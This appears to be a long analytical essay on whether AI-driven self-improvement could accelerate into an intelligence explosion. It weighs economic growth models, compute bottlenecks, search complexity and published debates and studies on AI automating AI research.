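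Over longer periods, culture has produced faster-than-exponential growth. In a 1993 study, the economist Michael Kremer argued that larger populations had more ideas, and that better technology then fed larger populations. World population grew by less than 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. The early figures are rough estimates, but the acceleration is too large to be an error. It ended when richer families began to have fewer children. With AI, better technology again leads directly to more researchers, because more efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. The history of culture is therefore a poor argument that self-improvement would be linear, though the feedback between population and technology took thousands of years.

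### Shared content or better architecture

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but doubts that one system could leave the rest behind. In a debate that began in 2008, he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI improves mainly through content or through architecture (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Content is the many small, separable pieces of knowledge in a system, and architecture is the basic design that everything else depends on. Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10%.

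Yudkowsky argued that humans must have a better mental architecture than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees can't become scientists even in human society. Hanson attributed the difference to culture, which brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. Language made human culture more precise, and free hands and wide travel made it more useful. Hanson also said that chimpanzees fail at even simple human jobs because, like most animals, they refuse to take orders. That hardly explains why none has learned to read, though it may explain why they make poor workers.

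Hanson's other evidence is economic. He counts only three events that greatly and lastingly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each seems to have depended mainly on better ways to spread innovations. Most of the value of innovation also comes from many small improvements by many people. If a lone AI found twenty deep insights, each doubling its effectiveness, it would improve a millionfold. Hanson thought even this would be nowhere near enough to overtake the world, and he saw no evidence that there are that many insights of this kind to find.

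Yudkowsky replied that AI systems would find it hard to trade what they know. Two systems that had each learned about apples would store the idea differently, as if in different languages, so improvements would stay with whoever made them.

A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, compares their predictions with what happened and judges Hanson's slightly more accurate. In Hanson's favor, most developers now use the same architecture, improvements to it spread through the field, and computing power mattered more than Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts that Hanson considered promising and that modern AI systems don't need.

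A comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disputes the point about sharing. It argues that two language models can hardly exchange knowledge directly except by training on each other's outputs, and that averaging the weights of two models works only for image generators. The second claim is too strong, because developers also merge language models that started from the same base model. But Yudkowsky's language problem remains for unrelated models, and text is the usual way around it.

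### How AI systems could accumulate culture

The record since 2008 suggests that an AI cut off from everyone else's data and discoveries would fall behind. But an AI company can run many thousands of copies of one model, and those copies can share more than people can. A new copy has all of its predecessor's trained skills as soon as the weights have loaded, while a new human researcher needs over twenty years of education.

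In Henrich's equation, exact copying reduces α to zero, so even a tiny population keeps its skills. The other term may shrink too, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. A thousand copies would then contribute less than a thousand different researchers, unless the company gives them different instructions, data or training.

Sharing new discoveries is harder than copying old skills. Suppose each of 1,000 agents writes one 500-token note a day. To keep up, each agent must read 500,000 tokens a day, for a total of 500 million. With 10,000 agents, the total is 50 billion, a hundred times as much reading for ten times as many agents. Either somebody has to select and summarise the notes, or the company has to train the next model on them, which delays sharing until that model is ready.

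Agents that share their results well duplicate less work as their number grows, which raises λ in the growth equation. If β is 1, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.9 raises r from 0.6 to 0.9. Copies that all pursue the same idea lower λ. Culture could therefore make AI growth either more or less likely to accelerate.

### Experiments with AI agents

In 2023, Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. Voyager writes a short program for each new skill and saves the working ones in a library. It found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. When the researchers gave the library to another agent that had failed all four test tasks, that agent completed some of them.

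In 2025, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues had models keep a "cheatsheet" of useful methods while solving a series of problems. In one test, GPT-4o had to combine four numbers to make 24. Its success rate rose from about 10% to 99% after it discovered that a short program could try all the combinations and saved that program for later problems. Most of the gain came from this one discovery, so the test shows how valuable a single inherited idea can be. After that discovery, the model had nothing more to accumulate on this task.

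In 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained successive generations of reinforcement-learning agents that could watch a member of the previous generation while also exploring for themselves. In one task, the agents had to find the right order in which to visit a set of goals. Over several generations, they did better than agents that had the same total amount of experience in one long lifetime, but only when training balanced imitation with independent exploration.

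The gains from accumulated culture also depend on the underlying model. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 language-model agents play a resource-sharing game over ten generations. After each generation, the more successful half survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate and grew much richer than groups of GPT-4o agents, though results varied between runs.

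One model can also inherit improvements made with another, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold helped a newer Claude model. But all of these tasks had a clear score that separated good ideas from bad ones. Nobody has publicly demonstrated AI agents building up research knowledge over many generations in a field without such a score, where a mistaken note would reach every copy as quickly as a correct one.

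## Searching for better ideas in very large spaces

Shared knowledge gives AI researchers a better starting point, but they still have to find the next improvement among a vast number of possible changes. The fourth premise of the sceptical case is that this space is too large for even a very fast searcher.

Suppose a plan consists of several steps, each with ten options. There are 100 possible two-step plans, 10,000 four-step plans and 10 million seven-step plans. A searcher that can examine 10,000 plans therefore sees four steps ahead, and one that is a thousand times faster sees seven. With b options at each step, n evaluations reach a depth of:

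depth = ln n / ln b

Better judgement, which lowers b, can help much more than greater speed, which raises n and adds only a few steps. If a searcher can immediately rule out seven of the ten options at each step, 10,000 evaluations are enough to see eight steps ahead, because 3^8 is 6,561. Without that judgement, the same search would take 100 million evaluations, so the judgement has the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in speed.

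### Felten's chess argument

The computer scientist Ed Felten applied this pattern to recursive self-improvement in 2018, on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing capacity had grown exponentially, and so had the performance of the algorithms. If designing AI is like playing chess, an exponentially more intelligent machine would be only linearly better at designing its successor. Felten's equation for this is:

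dI/dt = c · ln I

Intelligence then grows roughly like T · ln T, where T is the elapsed time. When T doubles from 100 to 200, intelligence grows by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2 for linear growth.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found the same pattern in a larger set of data. Among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. In Go, the gain was 246 points. Tenfold increases were also associated with steady gains outside games. For example, three-day temperature forecasts improved by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase.

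These are correlations, and in chess the algorithms were improving along with the hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a calculation that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop processor. Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. Better methods for choosing which moves to examine had made most of that computation unnecessary.

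Felten's conclusion also depends on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. A gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four, so the odds rise roughly as the 0.6th power of computing power. If the ability to design AI behaves like the odds, ln I in the equation becomes I^0.6, and intelligence grows like T^2.5, so doubling the elapsed time multiplies it by 5.7. This forecast is very different from Felten's, though it uses the same chess data. Growth is still slower than exponential, which would require the exponent on I to be 1.

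In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten defends Elo as the natural scale, partly because the US Chess Federation spaces its skill classes 200 points apart. That is a good reason to use Elo for chess players, but not to expect research output to follow the same scale. Felten finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but acknowledges that nobody can know for sure. Still, the chess case shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong.

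Chess ratings also have a ceiling. A program that errs on 1% of its moves plays at least half of its 50-move games perfectly, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent and is at most about 200 Elo points below perfect play. Nobody knows whether AI design has a ceiling that close.

### The argument from computational complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Twenty cities have about 60 quadrillion possible routes. If a computer had just enough time to check them all, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 cities in the same time. Walsh argues that AI will run into many problems of this kind, where even exponential improvement makes little difference.

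The writer Ramez Naam applied the argument to self-improvement. If designing a mind of intelligence N takes effort proportional to N², an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself. Naam therefore concluded that there would be no runaway.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself to produce a successor with 100% of its intelligence. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computation, but a capable AI could obtain more or work for longer. Naam's assumption still matters for the growth equation because if research effort is proportional to N and the total effort needed rises with N², β is 2 and r is 0.5, so the loop fades. But Naam chose the exponent of 2 as an illustration and did not measure it.

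Gwern's broader reply is that complexity results usually concern exact solutions to worst-case problems, and people rarely need either. Researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the best possible length.

The same limits apply to human brains. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that an AI would only need better rules of thumb than people have to surpass them, not exact solutions to the hardest problems. Walsh accepts that AI mostly relies on such shortcuts, but adds that for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to find.

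Gwern also argues that a small advantage can decide a contest. By their ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. This is a good reason to expect large consequences from AI that is only somewhat better than people, but it is little evidence of how fast AI improves. Small advantages bear more directly on growth when they compound. If a research result depends on five stages whose contributions multiply, a system 20% better at each stage produces about 2.5 times as much.

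### Why the no-free-lunch theorem says little about research

Chollet's 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion relied partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only methods that suit particular problems.

Three coin flips, which have eight possible sequences, show how the theorem works. The rule that the third flip will match the second is right for four of them, and the opposite rule for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule can do better than 50%. The same is true of longer sequences, so even after a thousand heads in a row, the next flip would still be equally likely to be heads or tails.

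Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI, is that the actual world has patterns. One simple method for learning them is Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 probability that the next flip is heads. The rule can learn the bias of any coin. A person is more general and will notice when a sequence keeps alternating between heads and tails, while Laplace's rule stays near 50%. In a world with patterns, some methods work across far more problems than others, and they do only slightly worse on the problems that really are random.

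AI research has patterns of this kind. Similar designs often perform similarly, and results from small models help predict results from large ones, so a searcher can use past experiments to decide where to look next. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't show how much structure is left to exploit.

### How much harder ideas have become to find

The best historical evidence comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares the growth of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen by about 44%, so growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about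 every 13 years.

They also estimated β, which measures how much harder ideas get to find as a technology improves. The last column of the table shows the returns parameter r calculated from β, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress (λ = 1).

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed US companies (growth in sales) | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
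| US economy as a whole | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8–6.3 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5–7.2 | 0.1–0.2 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, yet chips have by far the lowest β. This is because chip density was growing by 35% a year, so the fall was small compared with the progress. Each doubling of density took about 15% more research than the one before (2^0.2), whereas each doubling of the economy's productivity would take more than ten times as much research as the one before (2^3.4).

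In most of these fields, a loop in which the technology did its own research would slow down over time. Estimates of r for AI software are mostly between about 1 and 4, closer to the value for chips than to the value for corn. The comparison is loose, because r depends on what counts as a doubling. Corn yields also depend on sunlight and soil, while a program can sometimes become a thousand times more efficient.

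Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the usual view that ideas are getting harder to find. Using 45 years of data on American companies, they found that the number of patents per unit of research input had risen, but that companies' growth, after accounting for their patents, had fallen. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if ideas are the bottleneck, the economy needs what many AI researchers would provide. More researchers may help much less if the problem lies elsewhere.

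Patents are a rough measure of ideas, since companies can patent smaller ideas. The dispute also matters less for AI software, where researchers measure efficiency gains directly. If a growing share of good ideas never made it into a finished model, r would fall just as it does when good ideas get rarer.

### A fixed pool of discoveries

Chollet offered a simple model of the problem in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random importance and requires a random amount of work. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most important set of remaining discoveries that can be completed in one career. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

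Chollet describes this as an exponential decline and assumes the same for an AI that researches AI. Under that assumption, each discovery speeds up the next, but the discoveries shrink so quickly that progress falls towards zero. The simulation doesn't really support an exponential decline, which would have the same percentage drop each time. The second researcher contributes 61% less than the first, but the third only 21% less than the second.

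The result also depends on a fixed pool of discoveries. Chollet notes that if there were infinitely many, progress would be proportional to effort. New fields can add to the pool, but Chollet assumes that they get harder to find in the same way, so that exponentially growing resources yield only linear progress overall.

### Why combinations can keep progress exponential

A pool of ideas can grow much faster if new ideas are combinations of old ones. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares ideas to recipes. Each recipe has a random quality, and only the best one found so far matters. In the basic case, quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail: each additional point of quality makes a recipe rarer by the same factor. If the average quality is 1, the best of n recipes has an expected quality of about:

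best = ln n + 0.58

The best of 1,000 recipes scores about 7.5 and the best of a million about 14.4. Doubling the best score requires roughly squaring the number of recipes. If researchers try exponentially more recipes over time, the best score rises only linearly, as sceptics expect.

But m ingredients can form 2^m recipes, since each ingredient is either included or left out. The natural logarithm of 2^m is about 0.69 · m, so the best score is roughly proportional to the number of ingredients.

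| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 28 |
| 80 | 1.2 trillion trillion | 56 |

Each time the number of ingredients doubles, the best score almost exactly doubles, so exponential growth in ingredients sustains exponential progress. A larger space contains better recipes, although sceptics cite its size, 2^m, to argue that it is too large to search.

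Researchers still have to find the better combinations. Testing every combination of 80 ingredients at a billion a second would take 38 million years. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations immediately, and repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most are like chicken ice cream. Very few combinations improve on all the earlier ones. One more ingredient doubles the number of combinations but adds only 0.69 such improvements on average. If researchers could go straight to the promising combinations, the work for each ingredient would stay manageable. The result therefore assumes that researchers are very good at judging which combinations are promising, and AI systems would need the same ability.

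The thickness of the tail matters too. If quality follows a normal distribution, exponential growth in ingredients still brings exponential progress, but at half the rate. Progress is only linear with some thinner tails, and faster than exponential with the lognormal, which has a somewhat thicker tail. Jones also treats the recipes as independent, though recipes that share most of their ingredients are probably similar in quality. Nobody has measured how the quality of improvements to AI is distributed.

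In Jones's model, ingredients grow exponentially because the number of human researchers does. With AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, the growth has to come from the loop. Suppose that the best score determines how efficient the software is, and so how many AI researchers the chips can run. If each researcher adds new ingredients at a constant rate, then:

dm/dt = c · m

This is exactly exponential growth, with r equal to 1. Growth is slower if new ingredients get harder to evaluate as their number rises, and faster if they get easier. With a normal distribution and a constant rate per researcher, r is only 0.5. Combinations make exponential progress possible without a fat tail of exceptionally good ideas, but growth is still exactly exponential only when r equals 1.

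### How well AI systems search

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the best direct test of AI judgement in choosing experiments. It has eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. A model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the result to design the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the same problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and took the best human attempt as the standard. A model that reaches the same score with half the experimental computation counts as twice as good.

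Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For the leading models, this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. In the growth equation, choosing better experiments acts like having more computing power to run them.

The models' final scores showed no similar acceleration. Both findings can be true because scores usually level off during an attempt, so a slightly better score can correspond to a large saving in computation. The human standard also came from only a few people per problem. Most importantly, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can decide what is worth studying.

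Tests of that ability are less favourable. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals for which experienced researchers had stated a preference. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals using only literature up to 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A proposal that nobody pursued may still be a good one, so this test partly measures how well a model predicts what researchers will choose to work on.

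The most impressive results are in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Understanding AI*, Alpöge found it with Claude. The proof had 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even with only two options per line, there would be far too many possible texts of that length to search blindly. Claude therefore needed very good judgement about which steps to try, although Alpöge guided the approach. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, so the search had succeeded without finding anything close to the shortest proof.

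The search for elliptic curves of high rank had a more modest outcome. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers or fractions are. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It is still unknown whether ranks have an upper limit. A computer can check a proposed record exactly, but the check doesn't supply the new idea needed to answer that question.

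### From exact checks to AI research

A proof checker makes a large search worthwhile because it never accepts a wrong proof. Most experiments in AI research are less reliable. Suppose a company tries 1,000 changes whose true effects follow a normal distribution. With an exact test, it would pick the best one, which is typically 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the test's random error is as large as the real differences between the changes, the one that scores highest has a true effect only about 2.3 standard deviations above average. With an exact test, the company could find a change that good by trying only about 55.

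Repeating each test reduces the error but takes more computation. Unlike a proven lemma, which a mathematician can build on indefinitely, a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

Success in mathematics therefore carries over best to the parts of AI research with precise tests that take little time or compute, such as making code run faster, where automated search already works. That success is also evidence of a more general ability to choose promising steps in a very large space, which should help with experiments too. TasteVal supports this for problems that people have already defined. The evidence is much weaker for choosing the problems themselves, which matters because an AI system that searches quickly in an unpromising direction will still make little progress.

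## Computing power, experiments and time as limits on each round

Even a well-chosen idea in AI research has to be tested, usually by training a model on scarce chips. A company can multiply its AI researchers much more easily than its chips. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* estimates that a leading company with human-level AI could run about 140,000 AI researchers, which might do the work of a million people because they would never stop or lose focus. A million people is about 100 times the human workforce the paper assumes. If the chips available for experiments stayed the same, the computing power for each person's worth of work would fall to about a hundredth of its previous level.

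Experiments already use most of the chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the other 90% went to experiments and other runs whose results never went directly into a product. AI systems that do research also need chips, so running more of these systems can leave fewer chips for experiments.

### How easily labour can replace computing power

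Economists measure how easily computing power and labour can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which companies change their ratio of computing power to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If the price of computing power halved relative to researchers' wages, companies with σ = 2 would use about four times as much computing power per researcher, because either input can easily replace the other. At σ = 0.5, they would use only about 1.4 times as much, because extra chips are of little use without people to run experiments on them.

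The usual formula combines labour L and computing power K into research effort, the R in the growth equation. If both start at 1 and have equal weight:

R = (½ · K^s + ½ · L^s)^(1/s), where s = 1 − 1/σ

If labour rises to 10 while computing power stays at 1, the increase in effort depends on σ. At σ = 2, s is ½. The square root of 10 is 3.16, its average with 1 is 2.08, and the square of that is 4.3, so effort rises 4.3-fold. At σ = 0.5, s is −1. The average of 1/10 and 1 is 0.55, and 1/0.55 is 1.8, so effort rises 1.8-fold.

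| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. Ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and a company near that limit can't add enough effort to compensate, so progress slows whatever the initial value of r.

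At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the loop is weaker because r is multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With that share and a fixed stock of chips, the central estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6. The original condition, r above 1, still applies in the long run only if σ is above 1.

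### Why the estimates conflict

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had bought. They collected figures on wages, staff, chip prices and training runs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. One calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means easy substitution, and another gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

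The first calculation counts raw computing power, while the second counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Suppose the price of computing halves while the largest runs become four times as big. A near-frontier experiment then costs twice as much. If the company spends a growing share of its research budget on chips, then by the first calculation it is switching to an input that has become cheaper. By the second, it is spending more on experiments that have become more expensive, presumably because it can't do without them.

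Better data might show which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, but that number is the main input in the second calculation. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments suggests a very different ratio for the same year, unless the two sources define research computing differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from the limited data that AI software can't take off on its own if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that it is unclear whether they must.

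Sceptics also borrow estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing, 0.7, would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers any limit below ten times implausible. Unlike a washing-machine factory, an AI company can try out a new process at a thousandth of the scale and benefit greatly from brilliant workers. In an informal survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would speed up sixfold if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

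Forethought also points out that economists usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the formula, doubling labour raises effort by 41% at σ = 1 and by 40% at σ = 0.83. Hardly any data could distinguish these two values, yet only the lower one puts a ceiling on effort as labour grows. Forethought thinks σ is most likely in this narrow range, where a shortage of chips would have little effect until late in an explosion.

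A company could learn much more from an experiment of its own. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper. Cheaper still would be a survey asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling the researchers alone would raise effort by 40% at σ = 0.83 and 41% at σ = 1, and no manager can tell those apart. With agents, the company could increase labour a hundredfold, and effort would then rise sixfold at σ = 0.83 and tenfold at σ = 1.

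### Methods that pay off only in large runs

A shortage of chips can also slow progress by keeping training runs small, which makes some new methods less valuable. Suppose a new network design needs a tenth as much computation as the old one in a small training run, and a twentieth as much in a run ten times larger. If a company adopts the design and then enlarges its runs tenfold, its efficiency gain over the old design doubles without any new discovery. Researchers call such progress scale-dependent.

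Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found signs that most measured progress in pre-training was of this kind. They compared small transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a fairly high error and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimated that the factor was about 77 at the scale of training in 2017. Later refinements to the transformer gave small gains that were about the same at every size they tested.

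Together, these changes could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. Two of them, the transformer and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and their value grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* similarly reports that three improvements that don't depend on scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, while scale-dependent ones can give 10- to 50-fold or more.

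The evidence has a large gap. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any they tried. They also leave out improvements made after pre-training, which have recently mattered a lot.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using somewhat higher estimates of the transformer's advantage, calculates that if training runs had stayed at one fairly small size, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort, so it falls in the same proportion. The estimate for language models drops from 1.9 to 1.0, and its range from 1.1–3.2 to 0.6–1.7. Even at the slower pace, most of the gains come from one invention, the transformer. But Eth and Davidson had already lowered their range for r partly because past progress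 relied on growing hardware, so applying this correction to their figures would count the same problem twice.

Another correction would raise r. Many estimates of r assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year. Epoch AI's essay gives a guess of about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including gains from better data and later stages of training. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold growth is 2.1 times as fast as threefold, so this change alone would double r and roughly cancel the halving.

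Companies may have found methods suited to large runs because they were paying for large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that work well at that scale, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Forethought adds that each new scale may open up new methods, in which case, if an explosion began with much larger computers, there would be more to discover than past progress suggests.

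*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the strictest dependence of software progress on computing power. Halving the growth rate of computing power then also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months would instead double every eight. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion from the start, so the model can't show whether one is possible.

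People who disagree about these bottlenecks can still make similar forecasts. In 2025, Forethought put the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%. A 2026 essay published by Epoch AI predicts strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of a gain of that size.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Chips are only one of the constraints Lambert considers. In "lossy self-improvement", AI models become central to building their successors, but friction uses up a growing share of the gain as companies add agents and computing power.

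The first friction is that the kind of research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at other tasks.

The second friction is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, under which a project would go only ten times as fast if agents did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The third friction is that companies must decide which projects get chips. Lambert considers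 it minor but expects people to keep making those decisions.

All this stems from what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake": the more scientists understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. In the growth equation, duplicated work lowers λ and growing complexity raises β. A constant friction only slows the pace.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports the point about agents. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. An agent found its first improvements more cheaply but had almost stopped progressing after a few thousand dollars. The agent's results come from a single run, and a better model might get further. Lambert's evidence for the complexity brake is weaker because it relies on a decline in patents per person since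 the 19th century, which has little bearing on software.

Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. How strongly this counts against exponential improvement depends on the measure of progress, since linear growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in the computation that an older method would have needed to reach the same score.

### Cannell's case against growth in days

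In some scenarios, AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell argues that this would take an improvement of many orders of magnitude in the number of chips, their efficiency or the software, and that none of these improvements is likely to happen that fast.

New chips take months or years to produce, and current manufacturing methods are nearing their physical limits. Yudkowsky argued that there was plenty of room for improvement because the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum. Cannell replies that only a computer able to run every step in reverse could approach that minimum, and that such a machine would probably be enormous, slow or prone to errors. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the best practical design.

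Cannell uses video games to argue that hardware also limits software. Programmers took only a few years to get nearly everything out of each new generation of hardware, and no one, however clever, could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari. Evolution and human researchers also both arrived at neural networks, which Cannell takes as a sign that no vastly better approach is within easy reach.

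Cannell then calculates how long retraining would take. Suppose training a human-level system takes 10^24 operations, each further level takes ten times as many, and an AI somehow controls all of the world's roughly one million best AI chips. Together the chips perform about 10^26 operations a day. Training the first level above human then takes 2.4 hours, the second a day and the third ten days. If human level takes 10^26 operations instead, the first level above it takes ten days.

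These chip numbers are years out of date, but each level needs ten times the computation, so ten times as many chips would gain only one more level in the same time. The argument's weak point is its assumption that software barely improves between levels. People learn from far fewer examples than current models do, which suggests that much more efficient software may be possible, even if the brain's energy efficiency is hard to beat. Cannell's argument is good evidence against growth in days, but it doesn't rule out very fast growth over months or years.

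### Getting more from each chip, and more chips

Forethought suggests that AI researchers could get more out of a fixed stock of chips by testing ideas on smaller models, designing experiments better, stopping hopeless ones early and making code run faster. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments at a given level of ability. On *TasteVal*, a leading model already chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

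Some of these gains are tightly limited. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Smaller experiments give only a one-time gain unless they keep shrinking relative to the largest runs. Whitfill and Wu show this with the example of a company that learns to test ideas at a thousandth of full size. It can run 1,000 times as many experiments, but the condition for an explosion stays the same because the advantage doesn't grow as the software improves.

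Small experiments can also mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Forethought replies that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This counts against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but less so if much of the measured progress came from the growth of those same runs.

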